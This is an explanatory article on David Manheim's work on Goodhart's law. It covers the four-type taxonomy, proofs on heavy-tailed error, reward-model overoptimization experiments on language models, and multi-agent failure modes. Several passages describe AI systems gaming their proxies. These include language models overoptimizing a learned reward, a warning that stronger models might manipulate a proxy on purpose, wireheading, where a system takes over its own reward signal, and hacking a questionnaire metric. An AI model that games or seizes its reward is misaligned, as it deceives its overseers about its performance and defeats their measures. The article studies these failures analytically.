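# David Manheim's research on Goodhart's law and the failure of metrics

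## Goodhart's law and the ways a single optimizer's metric can fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure of something people care about tends to become less accurate once they use it to guide decisions. For example, a school wants its pupils to learn but cannot see learning directly, so it gives them tests. As long as nobody acts on the results, the scores are a fair guide to who has learned what. But when the school makes graduation depend on the scores, or the district ties teachers' pay to them, the lessons change. Pupils learn to plug each multiple-choice answer into the equation to see which one works, which raises their scores even if they still can't solve an equation.

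That last trick comes from *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* (2016), an essay that the researcher David Manheim wrote for the blog Ribbonfarm. The essay focuses on the point when a measure becomes a metric. A measure is any number one can read off a system, and a metric is a measure that somebody uses to make decisions or give rewards. Investors look at bond ratings because ratings measure the risk of default. Once a regulator uses those ratings to set banks' capital reserves, they are a metric, and a bank has reason to care about the rating apart from the risk. A metric used this way is also called a proxy, because it stands in for the goal, which is what the person in charge wants.

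### The original claims

Goodhart's law began as an observation about money by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to count money, and each bank tended to pick the total that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would explain some of that, but Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) being struck that the breakdown looked worst in the totals the banks had chosen as targets.

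At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that this was consistent with "Goodhart's Law", the idea that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited, largely British observation and no deeper analysis. The Sydney paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), discusses a policy that the UK authorities adopted in 1971 and found "troublesome and at times unhappy" to operate.

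Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, independently reached a similar view, arguably earlier. Scholars usually cite the 1979 printing of his paper, and a journal reissued it as Campbell (2011). He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track.

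Campbell called his own evidence "predominantly anecdotal". One of his examples was Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He explained that votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for much. In Texarkana, outside contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains were found to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests may well be good indicators under ordinary teaching.

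Most people now quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." a sentence neither man wrote. Keith Hoskin recast Goodhart's remark in a 1996 chapter on accountability, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the new version in her 1997 article on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*.

The slogan is broader than Goodhart's original claim, and not obviously true. Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that a thermostat targets the room temperature it measures, yet the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. Likewise, the number of smallpox infections is an excellent target for a campaign to end smallpox. Goodhart's "statistical regularity" was a relation between the money supply and the economy, and the trouble came from trying to change one by controlling the other. This objection seems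 right, and the formal work discussed below distinguishes the metric from the goal.

### Manheim and the order of the works

Manheim describes himself as the founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, an Israeli organization whose research and policy work he leads, and as a visiting lecturer at the Technion. His essay on measurement appeared in June 2016. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment, published a post that named four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. He and Manheim expanded it into a joint paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, in March 2018. In MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, Garrabrant credits Manheim with helping to write up his taxonomy, so the four names are Garrabrant's. The joint paper added the subtypes and most of the formal set-up.

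Manheim then wrote practical guidance on designing metrics. The first version, Manheim (2018), *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, dates from November 2018. A paper on failures among several interacting agents followed in 2019, and the journal version of the guidance, Manheim (2023), *Building less-flawed metrics*, came out in October 2023.

### The 2018 model

Manheim and Garrabrant begin with a system that can be in any of a set of states. A state s might be one candidate in a pool, or a whole economy on a given day. The goal G(s) assigns each state a number for how much the person in charge, called the regulator, values it. The regulator doesn't know G well enough to act on it, so they use a metric M(s), which also assigns each state a number. In the basic version, the regulator picks a threshold c and permits only the states where M(s) is at least c, and optimizing harder means raising c.

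In their definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy metric collapse. The goal may get worse, or it may keep improving more slowly while the metric becomes a poorer guide to it. Overoptimization is the stage where pushing the metric further no longer helps the goal, or harms it.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. Only the adversarial kind needs a second agent with its own goals. Most people have this kind in mind when they quote Goodhart, whose central bankers did face a public that could react to them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, that the types tend to appear in a certain order as optimization increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They qualify this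 with "roughly speaking" and give no proof.

The model relies heavily on the distinction between selecting and intervening. A college that admits only applicants with high scores is selecting, because it changes who attends without changing any applicant's ability or score. A college that raises its students' scores, by coaching them or editing the records, is intervening. It changes the states themselves, and possibly the process that tied scores to ability. Regressional and extremal failures can happen under selection alone, but causal failure requires an intervention, so it does not occur when the regulator only picks out states where the metric is already high.

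Manheim and Garrabrant give each type of failure a "simple model" of a line or two, with no numbers or theorems. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a later mathematical treatment, credits them with separating the cases but not with fully formalizing the problem, which is a fair description. The models show that each failure is possible but leave open how common or severe it is. Small numerical examples help clarify what each model does and doesn't imply.

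### Regressional Goodhart

Here the metric is the goal plus random error, M = G + noise, so selecting for a high M selects for both a high G and high noise. Suppose the goal and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a state scores M = 4. Because the two parts have the same spread, each is expected to contribute half the score, so the expected G is 2. In general, the expected G is M multiplied by the goal's share of the total variance. If the noise had variance 3, the expected G for the same score would be only 1.

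Raising the threshold still increases the average value of the goal, but it also widens the gap between the metric and the goal. With a threshold of 2, the permitted states average about 2.6 on the metric and 1.3 on the goal. With a threshold of 4, they average about 4.4 and 2.2. The metric also becomes much less useful for telling which of the permitted states are better on the goal. The correlation between the metric M and the goal G is about 0.71 across all states, but about 0.27 among states that score at least 4 on the metric.

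MIRI illustrates the effect with basketball. Height helps, but the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-foot man in his twenties probably wouldn't be as good. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the simplest and most fundamental of the effects, because no inexact metric can avoid it. (Some researchers doubt that so mild an effect deserves Goodhart's name.)

A regulator can at least avoid disappointment by using the Bayes estimate, which Demski and Garrabrant point to. It shrinks a noisy score toward typical values, so in the example above a 4 is read as a 2. With this kind of noise, the correction changes the forecast but not the ranking, because halving every score keeps them in the same order. With other kinds, it can also change the choice. In their example, the goal is normal with variance 1 and the metric is off by exactly 10, up or down with equal odds. A reading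 of 10.5 almost certainly means a goal of 0.5 with 10 added, and a reading of −8 almost certainly means a goal of 2 with 10 taken away. The naive regulator picks the first state and the Bayesian picks the second. But the estimate often takes too much computation to be practical, and its accuracy depends on the assumptions made about the noise.

### Extremal Goodhart

Regressional error occurs at every level of the metric. Extremal error occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the relation between metric and goal that held among ordinary states no longer holds. In MIRI's example, height usually goes with basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways a system can reach such a region.

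They call the first kind "model insufficiency." A single rule connects goal and metric everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version of it from a limited range. Suppose each state has some quantity x and the true goal is G = x − 0.1x². All the data come from small x, where the squared term hardly matters, so the regulator adopts M = x. At x = 1 the metric is 1 and the goal is 0.9, so the metric looks like a very good proxy. The goal peaks at 2.5 when x = 5. By x = 10 the goal is back to 0, while the metric is 10.

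Suppose the regulator uses the threshold rule and the available states are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 10. With no threshold, the average goal is about 1.67. A threshold of 2.5 raises it to about 1.88, the highest average any threshold can produce. A threshold of 5 brings it back to 1.67, the same as with no threshold, and a threshold of 8 cuts it to 0.87. A regulator who tried only low thresholds would see the average rise and might well conclude that a higher threshold would work better. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to underfitting in machine learning, where someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-degree terms are small in the region they observed.

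The second form is a change in regime, where the regulator has learned the correct rule for the ordinary region but a different rule applies beyond it. For example, the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Instruments can also cause a change in regime. An anemometer may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so that damage at a given reading is worse than the old records suggest.

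The model printed for this case is G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M is above a, where x and y are now fixed amounts. It is weaker than the surrounding description because the goal jumps at the boundary but still rises with the metric on both sides. If a = 10, x = 0 and y = −6, the goal rises to 10, drops to about 4 just past the boundary, and then rises again at the same rate, returning to 10 at M = 16. A regulator who stops at M = 12 has done badly, but one who reaches 20 has done better than anyone who stayed below the boundary. If y were larger than x, crossing the boundary would raise the goal. For a change of regime to make further optimization steadily harmful, the slope would also have to change, as it does in the Wadlow example.

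In both forms, weak optimization gives little or no warning. Demski and Garrabrant discuss one partial remedy, quantilization, which means deliberately optimizing less hard. The regulator starts from a distribution of options whose average error is acceptably small, keeps the top fraction by the metric, and picks one of those at random. All of the error could be in the fraction kept, so an average error of 0.1 can become an expected overestimate of up to 1 if the regulator keeps the top 10%, or up to 10 if it keeps the top 1%. Demski and Garrabrant don't know where a trustworthy starting distribution would come from.

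### Causal Goodhart

A simple example of the causal mistake is someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. In both cases the correlation is real, but the action doesn't cause the result the person wants.

Manheim and Garrabrant give a more serious example, in which a planner uses a good model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Windmills slow the wind, so building enough of them in one place breaks the old relationship between the place and its wind. This can happen even if the planner was not ignorant or uncertain about anything. Three diagrams then show where in the causal structure a regulator can intervene.

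**Shared cause.** Some factor X drives both the metric and the goal, and the regulator sets X. In the paper's example, a teacher gives two tests whose scores correlate partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. The teacher then trains everyone in test-taking. Suppose each score is the pupil's test-taking skill, X, plus an independent error, and that X and both errors have variance 1. Each score then has variance 2, the part they share has variance 1, and the correlation is 0.5. If the training brings all pupils to the same level of X, only the errors still vary and the correlation is 0. If it narrows the spread of X to a variance of 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.2.

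This need not be a bad outcome. If the training raises X to 3 for everybody, the average on both tests rises to 3. But a pupil who scores 5 on the first test now has the same expected score on the second as a pupil who scores 1, so selecting pupils by their first score no longer improves the expected second score.

In the **intermediary** case, the goal affects X, X affects the metric, and the regulator sets X. This makes the metric independent of the goal, so the regulator can raise the metric through X without changing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give no example for this diagram, but drilling pupils on the exact test items would fit it. General competence normally determines who can answer those items, but after the drill it no longer does.

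In **metric manipulation**, the regulator changes only the number, as when a teacher rewrites grades. Grades tell us less about learning if the teacher rewrites some of them, and nothing if the teacher rewrites them all. This example assumes that the teacher is the regulator. A teacher who alters grades to satisfy a school board is a separate agent with separate goals, so that case is adversarial Goodhart.

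Manheim and Garrabrant don't put every mistake about causes under this heading. The classification depends on what the regulator does. Pure selection cuts no arrows in the causal diagram, so the outcome depends only on the joint distribution of the goal and the metric. A false belief about causes can then do harm only by misleading the regulator about that distribution.

Suppose the regulator thinks the metric measures the goal directly, with an error of variance 1, but an unnoticed intermediary adds a second error of the same size. A score of 4 then implies an expected goal value of 1.33 instead of 2. This is regressional Goodhart with more noise than the regulator expected. An overlooked extra cause of the metric has the same effect if it behaves like the error the regulator had already assumed. The failure counts as extremal if the extra cause has a different distribution, because the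 regulator's model was insufficient, or if its effect is nonlinear, because there may be a change in regime. An overlooked shared cause can also look extremal, because the metric gives no information about the goal among states where that cause has the same value.

The same false belief produces a causal failure as soon as the regulator acts on it. Manheim's 2016 essay for Ribbonfarm gives an example from two university statistics courses. Grades in the first course predict grades in the second, and a department can use them for forecasting without knowing why. But if the department marks the first course more generously to improve results in the second, students will be happier but won't have learned any more statistics.

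## What proofs and experiments say about the single-optimizer types

In 2019 Zbetna Fvapynver, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected to the taxonomy's inclusion of regressional Goodhart because it "doesn't feel like something the original law was talking about." In the basketball example, height was an imperfect guide to ability before anybody selected on it, and it is no worse a guide at the top as long as seven-footers are still better on average than men of 6 feet 3. On this view, the shortfall results from a correlation that was always imperfect and has not collapsed, and only further failures should be called Goodhart's law.

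Manheim replied on 25 December 2019, mostly by recommending other writing. He cited the joint paper, which ties the regressional effect more closely to the fact that the highest scorers on one of two correlated measures are rarely the highest on the other, and his later posts on how optimizers differ. He did not address the claim that the metric is no worse at the top.

The joint paper answers the objection only through its definition. Manheim and Garrabrant count any collapse of the statistical relation caused by optimization as Goodhart's law, and the correlation does shrink among high scorers. The objector knew this but doubted that Garrabrant had it in mind. On this point, the two sides disagree only about what to call the effect. But the objection also assumes that a higher score still means a better state on average, and later mathematical work shows that this assumption can be false.

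### When random error is enough to do harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the regressional case, where the metric is the goal plus an independent error. They calculate the correlation between metric and goal among the top-scoring fraction of states as that fraction shrinks. They call the effect weak if the correlation drops to about zero and strong if it turns negative.

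When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly. The metric stays useful until the regulator keeps less than roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)) of the states, where ε is the error's standard deviation divided by the goal's. If ε is 0.1, that is about one state in 5 billion trillion. The average goal also keeps rising with the threshold, so the objector's description is right in this case.

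Other kinds of error behave differently because of their tails, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. A state with goal g passes a threshold m only if its error is at least m − g. A good state needs a small error to get through and a bad state needs a large one. What matters is how far the error tends to overshoot the minimum the state needed:

- With normal error, the overshoot shrinks as the required minimum grows. Good states overshoot more, so they still score higher on average than the bad states that got through.
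- With exponential error, the average overshoot is the same whatever the minimum. If the goal has an upper limit, then past a certain threshold the correlation is exactly zero and the average goal stops changing.
- With power-law error, the overshoot grows in proportion to the minimum. Bad states that get through do so by a wider margin than good ones, and the correlation turns negative.

Suppose, for example, that a metric is the sum of the goal and an error. The goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The error is always at least 0.1, and its chance of exceeding any larger value x is (0.1/x)⁴. Across all states, the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. The average goal value is about 0.95 among states that score above 1.1 on the metric, but it falls to 0.71 for those above 2 and 0.54 for those above 10, which is barely better than picking at random. Among the states above 10,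 those with a goal value of 0 score 13.3 on average and those with a goal value of 1 score 13.0.

If the goal also has a power-law tail, and that tail is thicker than the error's, the metric is an excellent guide among the highest scores, because an extreme score usually comes from an extremely good state. Its correlation with the goal becomes negative if the error has the thicker tail, though sometimes only under very strong selection. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the strong effect appears only when about one state in four million passes the selection.

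They draw a rough rule from this for anyone who can't rule out thick-tailed error. If the correlation between metric and goal is 0.9, it is risky to select more narrowly than the top 49%. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious, since in the example above the average goal value keeps improving until only about 5% of states pass.

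These results undercut the objection because they show that independent noise can make extra selection harmful without a change of regime or an intervention. They also make two of the types harder to distinguish. The model is regressional in form, but a regulator who learned the relation from ordinary scores would be wrong about extreme ones, which is how Manheim and Garrabrant describe extremal Goodhart.

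### When the error depends on the goal

When the error is independent of the goal, the harm from selection is limited. In the example, even extremely strong selection only brings the average goal back to where it would be with no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this limit disappears if the error can depend on the goal. In their worst case, large errors are most likely among the worst states, and the average goal falls without bound as the threshold rises, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

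*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works through two cases of dependence. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error. The correlation among top scorers still goes to zero while the average goal rises without limit, a combination the paper calls benign. Dependence changes only how fast this happens. If the goal has variance 4 and the error variance 1, a high threshold m gives an average goal of about 0.8m when the two are independent, about 0.71m when their covariance is 1, and about m when it is −1.

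The condition on the variances matters because, if the error varies more than the goal and moves strongly against it, the formula for the average goal turns negative, and raising the metric lowers the goal from the start. But the metric and the goal would then be negatively correlated among ordinary states too, so a regulator who checked past data would not have picked that metric.

In the second case, the goal is never below 0 and averages 1, and low-goal states are more prone to huge errors. Raising the threshold now drives the average goal toward 0, leaving the regulator worse off than with no selection. Oddly, the goal falls faster when the error tail is thinner. When huge errors are rarer overall, it takes an even worse state to produce one, so an extreme score indicates a lower goal.

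A regulator that wants to know how hard it can safely optimize a metric needs to know the shape of the error distribution far out in the tail and how the error varies with the goal. Ordinary data provide little information about either, even when the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.99.

### The reward-model experiment of 2022

Researchers soon applied the taxonomy to AI systems. Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, set out to match the four types to problems that come from giving a system the wrong purpose or incentives. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization in language models and used the types to interpret the results.

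Gao and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a "reward model" to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust a language model so that its answers score well. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. Directly measuring the damage from optimizing this proxy would require many human ratings, so the team used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They could then optimize against a proxy and measure the gold score at every stage.

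They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, the team tracked a distance d, the square root of a standard measure (the KL divergence) of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. These formulas fitted the gold score R:

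- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, with separate values for each method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The gold score returns to its starting value at twice the distance of the peak under the first formula, and at about 2.7 times that distance under the second. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

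Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up longer, and more training data also helped. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not increase overoptimization, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning needed far more distance than best-of-n for the same effect, so d can't be used to compare the strength of the two methods. Manheim had raised a similar problem in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (2019). He argued that counting samples is a poor model of most optimization, because a method such as gradient descent searches one region closely and ignores the rest.

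Gao and colleagues then matched the types to the formulas. They attributed the early slope, where each step raises the gold score by less than the proxy score, to regressional Goodhart. They expected extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible for β and the eventual fall in the gold score. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after it stops helping. Causal Goodhart would occur if length and quality were related only through a shared cause, such as how informative the writer is. Increasing length would then not improve quality, and in these experiments that would look much like regressional Goodhart.

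In their account, the distinction matters in practice because retraining the proxy would recover some of the extremal loss but none of the regressional loss. If developers collect fresh labels and train a new proxy k times along the way, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts a gain of β·d·log k, assuming the constants stay the same and the distances add up.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton left adversarial Goodhart out of "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" because they thought their GPT-3-series models weren't powerful enough to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They thought later systems might be, and warned that their scaling laws could then break down.

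The matching is an interpretation that the experiment doesn't test. Gao and colleagues prove that the gold score can't fall if the goal and the error are normally distributed, and they conclude that either the error has some other distribution or another type is involved. The later theorems on thick tails show that the first explanation is plausible. A curve that rises and falls is therefore good evidence of overoptimization but weak evidence of which type caused it. The gold model is also only a stand-in for what people want, so the experiment can't measure any gap between that and the model's scores.

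Mateusz responded to this sort of ambiguity with a different set of categories in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, which sorts the causes of Goodhart problems by the three things in its title. John Maxwell, commenting on Manheim's 2019 post, doubted that abstract categories could do much more than help people brainstorm, since a particular technique may lack the flaws its category predicts and have others. Demski agreed that the categories should mainly serve to raise concerns, but thought that with existential risk at stake, even vague concerns deserve attention until there is a good argument against them. Maxwell replied that a concern can be too vague to argue against, and that it is then more useful to make it concrete.

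### Manheim's forecast about causal mistakes

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim argued that regressional and extremal failures are dangerous but well understood. Both come from optimizing too hard, so developers can limit how strongly a system optimizes, keep updating its metric, and check with something outside the system before it enters unfamiliar conditions.

Manheim thought causal mistakes would be harder to avoid by being careful, partly because they can happen with little optimization. In *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* he gives the example of filling a cup. Overfilling it until the water spills is an extremal failure. A causal failure might be moving the cup next to a wall to catch more water and breaking it against the wall. This action changes how the system works without pushing any quantity to an extreme.

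Another reason is that causes are hard to learn. Manheim argued that even randomized trials don't reveal the whole causal structure unless they test every combination of factors, and that building AI won't make the problem easier. He also stressed that the damage can be severe and slow to appear. His example is a planner who kills birds to protect crops because they eat grain, but overlooks that they also eat pests.

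He regarded all of this as a restatement of familiar points. Two further conclusions he thought less well appreciated:

Causal mistakes should appear when early AI systems are fully deployed, rather than in earlier, limited tests. In existing systems, people usually choose the available actions using their own understanding of causes, and test environments are simple and well specified. These mistakes start when a system can take arbitrary actions in a world that nobody fully understands.

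Some researchers propose impact minimization, which means building AI systems that avoid large side effects. But a system would have to predict those effects with the same faulty causal model that produced the bad plan. People who approve a plan based on its projected results have the same problem.

One commenter thought that existing research programmes already covered the problem, since a well-designed AI would know that its causal model might be wrong and act conservatively when the risk was high. Manheim disagreed but said he hadn't followed that work closely, and he allowed that an AI might be able to spot areas where it doesn't understand the causes and take extra care there. Another commenter asked in what sense Manheim thought inferring causes was computationally hard. He cited one paper and said that complexity theory wasn't his field. His claim about computational hardness was the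 weakest part of his case, because a problem can be intractable in the worst case and still be manageable in most real ones.

A third commenter suggested having the AI explain how its plan would affect the metric. If the goal is happiness and the metric is an online questionnaire, people can tell that a plan to hack the questionnaire is bad even if they don't understand how the hack works. Manheim replied that this works only where people understand the domain, and often they don't. They do seem to understand the questionnaire case, so the proposal would catch some causal failures and miss others.

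There is little evidence for the deployment forecast. The experiment by Gao and colleagues can't test it, because the scored answers had no effect on the gold model or on anything else that produced later scores. None of their results required a causal explanation, as Manheim would predict, but we would also see this if causal failures were rare.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang comes closer. An algorithm recommends content, with each item represented by a number, and the user says whether they would like a higher or lower one. The user's preference also drifts toward what they have already seen. The designers test 100,000 versions of the algorithm on a model that is accurate except that it underestimates this drift. Across all versions, the test score and the true score have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best test score, 61,099, has a true score of 986, while the highest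 true score of any version is 56,539.

This is the mechanism Manheim described, where a test misses how the system will change the people who use it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a similar lesson, that tests on fixed data miss such feedback, but they don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence. They are right to be careful, because a single exact match between recommendation and preference can score up to 100,000 points, more than any of these totals, so one near-match could account for most of the gap. The type is also debatable, because the deployed algorithm alters its users, which is causal, but the designers only selected among versions using a wrong model, which counts as extremal under Manheim and Garrabrant's rule.

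The forecast is probably too strong as a claim about timing. Manheim mentioned a possible counterexample, a second-hand story that OpenAI gave a learning system a web browser and a mouse during development and the whole system crashed. A test can expose causal mistakes if it is open enough. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that a test can't reveal effects it leaves out. The point about impact minimization also holds for any method that relies on the same causal model as the plan.

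### Choosing among samples and steering the world

While discussing their joint paper and afterward, Manheim and Garrabrant struggled with the distinction between selection and control, which Abram Demski later clarified. A selection process can examine many options without changing the wider world, as when engineers simulate thousands of rocket designs and keep the best. A control process, such as a guidance system in flight, can reach a state only by steering there, and usually can't go back and try again.

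In 2019 Manheim argued that regressional and extremal failures are worse in selection, which searches widely and can land on strange options. Causal failures seemed to him more serious in control, because the system can't reset after its own actions change how things work. Causal failures can still happen in selection if the sampling itself does damage. For example, enough test launches could leave so much debris in orbit that later tests hit it.

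Demski at first thought it best to apply Goodhart's law only to selection, except perhaps in the causal case. A selection process has a proxy it can measure and a true value it can't, so an observer can compare the two. People infer a controller's goal from the outcome it steers toward, which leaves no separate proxy to compare with the goal. Demski argued that if a controller plans by comparing options internally, that planning is selection and the law applies to it. He also said he had never been comfortable placing wireheading, where a learning system takes over its own reward signal, under any of the four types.

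Manheim agreed that the two cases differ but thought the connections were worth recording, and he acknowledged that his own account was still fuzzy. Demski then withdrew part of his claim, accepting that the types might apply to controllers but thinking the application was more complicated. In selection, the true value is out of reach, whereas wireheading makes sense only if the system has partial access to the true value and then cuts the connection.

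## Failures that arise when several agents optimize at once

In adversarial Goodhart, a second party, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the agent, has different goals from the regulator, knows which metric the regulator uses, and exploits it. Manheim (2019) gives the example of Enron in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Some electricity grids use an optimization program with known criteria to set prices and decide which plants run. A company that owns plants or power lines can schedule maintenance to push those prices in its favour, and Enron did so legally.

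### Exploiting a known metric

Manheim and Garrabrant name their model of this failure after Campbell's law. The regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is anything else that raises the score. After seeing the regulator's metric, the agent picks its own, M_A = G_A·X, where G_A is the agent's goal. By itself, M_A is a useless proxy for that goal because it is as high when G_A and X are both strongly negative as when both are strongly positive. An agent that selected on M_A alone would get as many terrible states as good ones.

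The regulator then removes most of the terrible ones, because a state with a strongly negative X rarely scores well on M_R. Suppose G_R, G_A and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the regulator keeps only states where M_R is at least 2. This selection raises the average X from 0 to about 1.32 and the correlation between the agent's metric and goal from 0 to about 0.87. The agent's selection also hurts the regulator, because it favours states where X is far from zero, which makes X account for more of the regulator's score.

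The agent's metric and goal start out uncorrelated only if the mean of X, μ, is 0, although Manheim and Garrabrant state that this holds when X is normal with any mean. When G_A is independent of X, the covariance is μ times the variance of G_A, so if X averages 1 in the example above, the correlation is 0.71 before the regulator does anything. The error doesn't invalidate the mechanism, but the mechanism is contrived, because an agent who can observe both G_A and X would do better to look for states where both are high. The model mainly shows that a metric can be worthless until somebody else starts selecting.

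In a cobra effect, the regulator pays the agent to raise the metric. The name comes from a story about colonial India in which British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it, leaving more snakes than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the episode "supposed", so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

Formally, the reward adds the regulator's metric to the agent's goal. The agent then looks for anything that raises the metric, including causes the regulator ignored because they had never varied. If nobody bred cobras before the reward, the number of dead cobras would have been a fair guide to the number removed from the wild. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect because the agent changes how the system works. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects. For example, a school paid according to its average test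 score could turn away weak applicants, raising the average without teaching anyone anything.

### The five modes of 2019

Manheim extended this to agents who interact with each other as well as with a regulator. He defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could have done well in some circumstances harms its own results because of what other agents do, whether or not anyone intends the harm. The definition covers only harm to the agents themselves, so two pricing programs that successfully collude against their customers haven't failed in this sense. His five failure modes are accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial optimization, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option.

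**Accidental steering** happens when several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them didn't anticipate. In Manheim's first model, the goal equals the metric up to some threshold, and beyond it the goal equals the threshold minus the metric. If the threshold is 10 and each agent raises the metric by 4, one agent brings the metric and the goal to 4, and two bring them to 8. With a third, the metric reaches 12 and the goal drops to −2. In a variant of the model, each agent sees only its own variable, so its metric reads 4 whether or not the group has crossed the threshold. Manheim compares this to fishing fleets in separate regions that can each see only their local stock while the whole population approaches collapse.

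Manheim's best-documented case is a price spiral that the biologist Michael Eisen noticed on Amazon. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) writes that a member of his lab wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rule behind each one. Once a day, one seller set its price to 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other seller then set its price to 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that this second seller didn't own the book and needed a margin to buy the first seller's copy if anyone placed an order. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next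 day the first seller cut its price to $106.23, and the second followed to $134.97. Under the same two rules, the higher price would have passed its old peak in about seven weeks.

Either pricing rule would have been harmless against a competitor with a fixed price, so this is a good example of a failure that no single agent could cause. But it doesn't fit Manheim's equations, because there was no threshold to cross, and any two factors whose product is above 1 will start a spiral. The damage was also slight, since the sellers were only left with a book that nobody would buy.

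In a **coordination failure**, agents clash even though their goals are compatible. In Manheim's model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and use whatever money they have left to exploit their share. Suppose two agents with the same goal have 10 each and both bid 4. Each gets half the resource and has 6 left to exploit it. If both had bid 0.01, each would still have gotten half and would have had 9.99 left. The higher bids waste almost 8 of their combined 20.

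This happens only if the agents have no prior knowledge of each other, as Manheim assumes. If they knew that they shared a goal and were equally good at using the resource, either one could improve the outcome by bidding slightly less. Near an equal split, this would shift a little of the resource to the other agent with almost no loss to the shared goal, and it would free some money. Manheim's real-world parallel is scientific funding, where competing for grants takes time away from research.

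He also writes that coordination "can in general be considered impossible", citing a 1973 theorem by Allan Gibbard. But that theorem is about people manipulating voting schemes to get an outcome they prefer, and agents with identical preferences have no reason to do this. Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that such agents can coordinate if one announces what it will do and the others follow. The difficult cases are those where the agents can't communicate in time or don't realize they need to.

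**Adversarial optimization** occurs when an opponent knows where the victim's model is weak and steers the victim there. For example, a chess engine can choose the openings its opponent plays worst. One of Manheim's models is a form of regressional Goodhart in which an opponent increases the error. The victim sees the true value plus noise, and the opponent can select states where the noise is large. In the earlier regressional example, where the goal and the noise both had variance 1, a score of 4 implied an expected value of 2. If an opponent has picked states where the noise has variance 9, the victim still expects 2 from a score of 4, but the right estimate is 0.4.

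**Input spoofing and filtering** corrupts the evidence a victim learns from. An opponent can add false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hide true evidence, as traders do when they make deals in venues that other traders can't see. In **goal co-option**, the opponent controls a system the victim runs on or relies on, and can change the victim's objective, data or output. This is closer to an ordinary security breach than to a problem with metrics.

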